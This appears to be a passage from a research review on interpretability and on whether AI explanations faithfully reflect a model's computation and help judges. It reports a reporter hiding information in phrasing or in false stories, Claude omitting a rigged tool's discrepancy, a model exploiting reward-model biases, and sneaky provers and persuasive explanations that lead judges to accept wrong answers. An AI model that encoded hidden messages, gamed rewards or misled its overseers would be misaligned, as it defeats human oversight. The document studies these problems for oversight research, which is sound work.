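### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

To use an oracle, a researcher has to know what to ask, but a method Anthropic published in May 2026 needs no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

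They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. Both models start as copies of the solver, although the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers. They first train on summaries that Claude wrote of the text behind each activation, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

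Contestants had proposed much the same idea for the vault. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* announced $274,000 in awards for ways to get an honest reporter. One common proposal was to have a second AI guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and to reward the reporter when the guess was good. In the Center's simple counterexample, the reporter passes information in code by varying its phrasing without changing its meaning. In a harder one, the reporter encodes information in its choice among false stories that people can't rule out, and the second AI learns what each choice stands for.

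Anthropic's researchers found little sign of a hidden code in the explanations' phrasing. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

The other kind of code is harder to rule out. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers told Claude to write false statements about each text instead of summaries, and began training the two models on those statements. By the end of training, the FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 when training began with the usual summaries, yet 99.3% of the verbalizer's claims about the text were implausible. Even with the usual summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

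The false explanations still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, which described the end of the text, reached 0.67. The results also come from one small model. Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about themes were correct 64% of the time, but its claims about named things only 28% and about details only 24%.

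Šekrst and Geld (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation even if it wrongly describes what the activation does. For example, explanations from Slava Chalnev's independent version of the method could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

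Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, address invented claims by limiting what the explainer does. One model reconstructs the text behind an activation, and a separate frozen model answers questions using only that reconstruction. This method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative, and details up to 9.3 points better. But because it is designed to turn activations back into text, people who already have the solver's text would learn little from it about what the solver did with that text.

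### When the explanations were right about the solver

Claims about the input text are easy to check, but claims about the solver itself matter more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check some of these claims about the solver.

In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that. The researchers then traced the computation, much as Anthropic had earlier done for 36 + 59. They found signals for a number ending in 91 while Claude was still reading the problem, and these influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The explainer revealed part of the solver's process that the written answer had left out.

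The researchers also tested whether changing an explanation would change what Claude did. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to describe a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The explanation therefore identified something that affected the output, though it also mentioned text that wasn't in the prompt.

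Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that suspicion. When they made test questions look more like ordinary requests, the verbalizer's explanations mentioned tests less often or equally often. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations mentioned tests in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10, Claude had never written that it suspected a test. On one evaluation, though, the explanations showed less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed. These results support using the method to compare situations, but not to estimate how strongly Claude suspects a test in any one of them.

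Another success is harder to interpret. An AI auditor used the verbalizer to discover, without searching the training data, that a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was exploiting known biases in the scorers used in training. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) lists this as a known risk. A correct lead may still be useful to an auditor wherever it came from, but the *Taboo* test is better evidence that an explainer can read activations, because the oracle's own weights had never contained the secret.

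### Whether a model explains itself best

A separate explainer might be at a disadvantage if a model has special access to its own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to explain the same solver, including copies of the solver and different models.

In two of their tasks, the solver was Qwen3-8B and the right answers came from experiments on it. One experiment gave the solver an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the solver's next word would change, and to what. In the other, the solver got a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what would happen to its answer without the hint. The table gives the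 share of predictions that were exactly right.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no training to explain | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The copy did better than the other model, but only after training. The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer would change in about half.

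The remaining task was to describe *features*, which are directions in the solver's activations that respond to particular kinds of input, such as city names. A copy of the solver, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the solver, scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to convert the solver's activations into its own format. These scores are rough because the existing descriptions were often poor. The researchers examined 100 answers that had scored zero and judged only about 27% to be real mistakes by the explainer.

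"Explaining itself" is meant loosely here, because Li and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained a copy of it to do the explaining. The copy was therefore a separate explainer, and their results favour starting such an explainer from the solver's own weights, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and as Anthropic's researchers did.

The advantage doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the solver, described the solver's features as well as the copy did, scoring 77.0. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model reads its own activations more easily simply because it already works in their format, while any other model has to learn to convert them. On the hint task, where the explainers saw only text, a copy may have done well partly because it would have reacted to the hint the same way the solver did.

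The experiments also partly address the human simulator problem. The labels record what the solver did when researchers intervened, rather than what people believed about it, so an explainer that described only what people would expect would lose reward whenever the solver did something else. This works for questions that an experiment can settle, such as whether a hint mattered. The experiments don't provide a label for the diamond behind the screen, because researchers would first have to know which activations represent the diamond.

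Li and colleagues advise checking the explainer against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, even on questions that experiments can settle. Such an explainer would mainly save work by suggesting which experiments to run. Using it at length may still take a lot of compute. Anthropic's verbalizer is as large as the solver and can write almost 500 tokens about a single activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token chain of thought could take nearly five million tokens.

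## Tests of whether explanations match the solver and help a judge

Researchers can test an explainer without looking at the solver's activations. Some have measured whether explanations help a reader predict what a model will do, and others have measured whether they help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Predicting the solver's next answer

Mayne and colleagues had each model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. They then picked a similar patient from the same data, one who differed in at most two recorded facts. Another model, the predictor, forecast the first model's answer for this second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

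gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of its errors, and the gain is 33%.

The 18 models ranged from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their gains of 11% to 37% correspond to only 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, because the predictors were already fairly accurate. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Better explanations could not remove some of the remaining errors, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try. A predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would score only 77.8%, while Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6%.

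Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the second answer wrong.

Gains fell only slightly when a model from another family that had given the same answer wrote the explanation, which is the result that matters for a separate explainer. The largest drop was from 35.9% to 31.7%, for the GPT-5 models, and the smallest was from 35.0% to 33.2%, for the Gemma 3 models. The substitute explanations therefore kept around nine tenths of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no information about the original model and were explaining their own answers. Models that agree on an answer probably tend to rely on the same facts.

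A translator could therefore score 30% by writing what any competent model would say. To show that its explanations convey something about this solver, it has to score higher than an outsider's explanations. Even models explaining themselves beat outsiders by only 2 to 4 points.

In mathematics, the test needs problems that the solver gets wrong, because anyone can predict a reliable solver's answers by working out the right ones. Suppose the solver adds 36 and 59 by rounding 59 up to 60, then adds 1 instead of subtracting it, and gets 97. One translation keeps the rounding. Another describes column addition with the mistake 6 + 9 = 17, which also gives 97. Readers then predict the solver's answer to 34 + 59. Those who saw the first translation should predict 95, while those who saw the second should predict 93, because its mistake doesn't affect 4 + 9. If the solver answers 95, only the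 translation that kept the rounding matches the solver's behavior.

### Running the steps without the question

In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a model writes its solution as a series of operations, leaving out the intermediate results and the final answer. An executor receives these steps without the original problem and tries to compute the answer. In the executor, GPT-4o-mini interprets the steps and ordinary software does the arithmetic. The explanation passes if the executor gets the correct answer.

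The pass rate depends heavily on the kind of problem. These are averages over four ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, counting only problems that it had originally answered correctly:

| Kind of problem | Executor also got the right answer |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 95.4% |
| Predicting what code does | 94.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 85.8% |
| Mixed logic and reasoning | 68.2% |
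| Questions that need several facts | 38.5% |

The last figure is low because a step such as "find out where the director was born" doesn't supply the birthplace.

The test measures self-sufficiency, meaning whether the steps alone are enough to reach the answer. It would probably catch the final KAIST translation of the library problem, whose only calculation gives 126 books when the answer is 168. It would miss Claude's false account of carrying the 1, because an executor can follow that account to the correct answer.

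Steps that run can also fail to fit the question. When OpenAI's sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, every later step followed logically, and an executor would have returned 75 without reporting an error. Yang catches such errors by comparing the result with the known answer, which a user doesn't have.

### Right answers with invalid working

Translation is harder when the solver's answer is right but its written argument is wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on synthetic word problems, where a program can check every step. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step needs. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on examples that all had valid working and at most 15 operations.

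| Operations in the problem | Answers that were right | Right answers with invalid working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid texts would look correct to a reader who didn't check them against the problem. Their arithmetic was correct, but in nearly every case a step used the wrong quantity. In the paper's example, the number of organs in each manatee is the number of salivary glands, 21, plus another quantity. Each salt marsh also has 21 manatees, so a solver that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right total, even though the sum is meaningless.

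Such coincidences are probably more common here than in ordinary arithmetic, because the problems use numbers that wrap round after 22, which leaves only 23 possible values. The models are also tiny by current standards, so 31.6% isn't an estimate for a commercial solver. But the proportion rose on problems harder than those in training, where people most need an explanation.

When the solver reaches a right answer through invalid working, the translator can reproduce the working or repair it. If the translator reproduces it, a careful verifier will reject the right answer. At 23 operations, the solver was right on 58.0% of problems, but was right with valid working on only 39.7%. In that case, a user who relied on the verifier would lose 18 points of accuracy, which would be another form of the legibility tax.

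If the translator repairs the argument, the verifier can accept all the right answers. But for almost a third of them, readers would get a derivation that the solver never wrote, and they might mistake it for a tidied version of the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee reward whichever version their verifier rates as more convincing, as long as the answer stays the same. Their training therefore favours repair only when the verifier detects the flaw.

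A repair could even be closer to what the solver did, because the solver may have used the concept of salivary glands internally but written down the wrong name. Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid text doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they didn't measure whether the text records the computation.

In another of their experiments, the models' text contained little argument to translate. They scrambled the opening sentences of each training example, about a fifth of the text, so the models learned to write a jumble first and readable steps afterwards. These models still got 83.9% of the 20-operation problems right, though none of the texts they wrote was a valid derivation. Models that wrote no working got 18.0% right. Written working can therefore be essential to the solver even when it is useless to a verifier.

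A translator could point out where the solver's working fails and then give a valid argument labelled as its own, rather than reproduce the error or silently repair it. Readers could then check the argument without mistaking it for the solver's. The KAIST reward includes no credit for this disclosure, and a verifier might well score such a text lower than one that repairs the error silently.

### Advisers who may be arguing for the wrong answer

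A translator that must keep the solver's answer is in much the same position as the adviser in a *consultancy* experiment. The experimenters assign the adviser an answer to argue for, usually with a 50% chance that it is right, and the judge decides whether to believe the argument.

A translator's answer comes from the solver instead of a coin toss, but the KAIST solver was wrong on 43% of its test problems, so the odds of having to defend a wrong answer were similar. The translator has less scope for deception than a typical adviser, who knows the right answer and can reply to the judge's questions. But the judge also can't expose a weak written argument by asking about it.

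*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, which uses one adviser, as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers. Judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. The advisers, many from New York University's debate team, could read the stories and quote from them. Judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% with two. The researchers attribute 52% of the errors with a single human adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Judges also did worse with a single human adviser than with GPT-4 in that role, which suggests that consultancy becomes less reliable as the adviser becomes more skilled.

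*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, that also found consultancy less accurate than debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kenton study found no consistent advantage for debate over judges who answered directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

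### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Overall accuracy can hide an explanation's effect on a judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 sessions with a GPT-4o adviser. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% before the conversation to 60.0% after it, because two large effects cancelled out. Adding up the paper's counts shows that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong.

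Suppose a translator explains the answers of a solver that is right 57% of the time, as the KAIST solver was, and readers respond as these people did. After reading the explanations, the share of the answers they accept that are right would fall from 68% to 64%. They would reject fewer answers, but the share of rejections that are justified would rise from 55% to 64%.

Carro and colleagues tried the same arrangement with a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about little-known technologies. Human accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the accuracy of a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 84% to 77%. These figures combine cases where the adviser was right and cases where it was wrong. In another condition, the researchers first gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief about each topic. Hearing from the adviser lowered its accuracy from 92%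 to 75% when the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. The adviser seems to have moved the judge away from the belief it was given, whether or not that belief was true.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes with GPT-4o's help. Written explanations, without any conversation, made people follow the model's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change their accuracy.

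Model judges behave similarly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. An ordinary justification made the judges more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, but did not clearly change their average ability to tell the two apart. Generic text unrelated to the question did not have this effect. Justifications written after the answer shifted the judges by almost the same amount as chains of thought written along with it.

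*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* includes stronger judges and different solvers. The table lists its results alongside those of Rahman and colleagues and Cai and colleagues. It gives the share of right and wrong answers that judges accepted, first without the explanation and then with it. Rows that name a single judge model come from the reasoning-chain study.

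| Judge | Task and source of the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o adviser | 62% → 84% | 39% → 63% |
| Average of 14 models (Cai and colleagues) | Questions about images, GPT-5.4 mini | 77% → 87% | 58% → 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual questions, Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Factual questions, Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |
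| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Factual questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 89% → 100% | 53% → 84% |
| GPT-4o | Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 93% → 89% | 1% → 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter when it read reasoning from the weak Qwen3-8B, rejecting more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, it accepted five times as many wrong answers as it did without any reasoning. This is a problem for a system that pairs a strong translator with a weak verifier. Factual questions may be an unfair test, because reasoning about who starred in a music video, for example, gives the judge little to check. Mathematics gives it more to check, and GPT-4o remained hard to fool there. However, Qwen3-8B became easier to fool as a judge, and it is closer to the weak verifiers used in the prover-verifier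 experiments.

Some newer models are exceptions. In Cai and colleagues' study, ordinary justifications led GPT-5.6 Luna to accept more right answers (83%, up from 77%) and fewer wrong ones (62%, down from 72%). An explanation can therefore help a judge, but developers have to measure both acceptance rates to know whether it has.

### Whether training the verifier would help

A defender of the split between solver and translator could reply that these model judges had no training for the task, and that training against a sneaky model may teach a verifier to resist plausible nonsense. The KAIST verifier also trains on faithful translations of the solver's mistakes, labelled as wrong, which are the cases that make consultancy dangerous.

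The older experiments give this reply some support, because Anil and colleagues' verifier and some of OpenAI's verifiers withstood further attacks. Kim and Lee offer only training curves as evidence that the KAIST system is robust.

Contractors' judgements got worse in OpenAI's small pilot, which suggests that even a robust verifier may not protect the people who read the explanations. Training a verifier also requires thousands of problems with known answers, and nobody has these for open research questions or most requests for advice.

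Developers could instead change how an ordinary judge works. Cai and colleagues found that telling models to judge persuasive explanations conservatively increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with the usual instructions, and telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction varied by model, raising one model's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowering another's by 1 point. Zhang and colleagues had an untrained verifier model question the prover before deciding, and the verifier accepted deliberately wrong answers in only 6.1% of runs in one test and 9.1% in another. These results suggest that a judge is harder to mislead when it works on the problem instead of only reading the explanation.

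Zhang and colleagues also analyse a more rigorous protection, where the judge ignores how convincing the explanation is and counts only its own checks. Suppose one in twenty entries in a long conference schedule conflicts with another. However well the model defends the schedule, 60 random checks have a less than 5% chance of missing every conflict. But if the judge wrongly reports a conflict on one check in a hundred, a perfect schedule will pass all 60 checks only about 55% of the time. The method is less suited to long proofs, because a single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. In a 1,000-step proof with one wrong step, 60 random checks have only a 6% chance of finding it.

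### Testing one translator on both counts

An experiment could measure both properties on the same explanations. Researchers would freeze an open model as the solver, so that they had its complete chain of thought, and use problems whose steps a program can check. Some problems should be harder than those in the solver's training, to produce right answers with invalid working. From the solver's output, they would take equal numbers of right and wrong answers and prepare five versions of each:

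- the answer alone
- the solver's own text
- a translation by the model before its training as a translator
- a translation by the trained translator
- an explanation by a different model that sees only the problem and the answer

People and a weaker model would judge whether each answer is right, seeing only one version of it, and the researchers would report separately how often the judges accepted right and wrong answers. People should have several minutes per problem, since OpenAI's 45-second limit may have favoured whatever was quickest to read. The trained translator would help a judge if its translations led the judge to accept more right answers than the answer alone did, without accepting more wrong ones, and if they did better than the solver's text and the untrained translation.

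Other readers would get the same texts and predict the solver's answers to altered problems, mostly ones the solver gets wrong. Their predictions would have to be more accurate with the trained translator's texts than with those from the model that never saw the solver's working.

Prediction tests might miss an influence that the altered problems don't vary, so on some problems the researchers would also run the solver with and without a hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did. If the hint changed the answer, an explanation that gives an ordinary derivation without mentioning the hint is misleading about the solver, even if the derivation is valid. The researchers could run the same test on explainers that read activations, which might do better when the solver's text leaves out the hint.

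Cases where the program finds a flaw in the solver's working would be the most interesting. The researchers could record whether the translator reproduced the flaw, repaired it silently or pointed it out, and compare the two scores for each group. Silent repairs would probably help judges accept right answers without helping readers predict the solver.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 380 independent judgements of wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 63% to 53% in the share of wrong answers accepted. For comparison, OpenAI's contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements in 2024.
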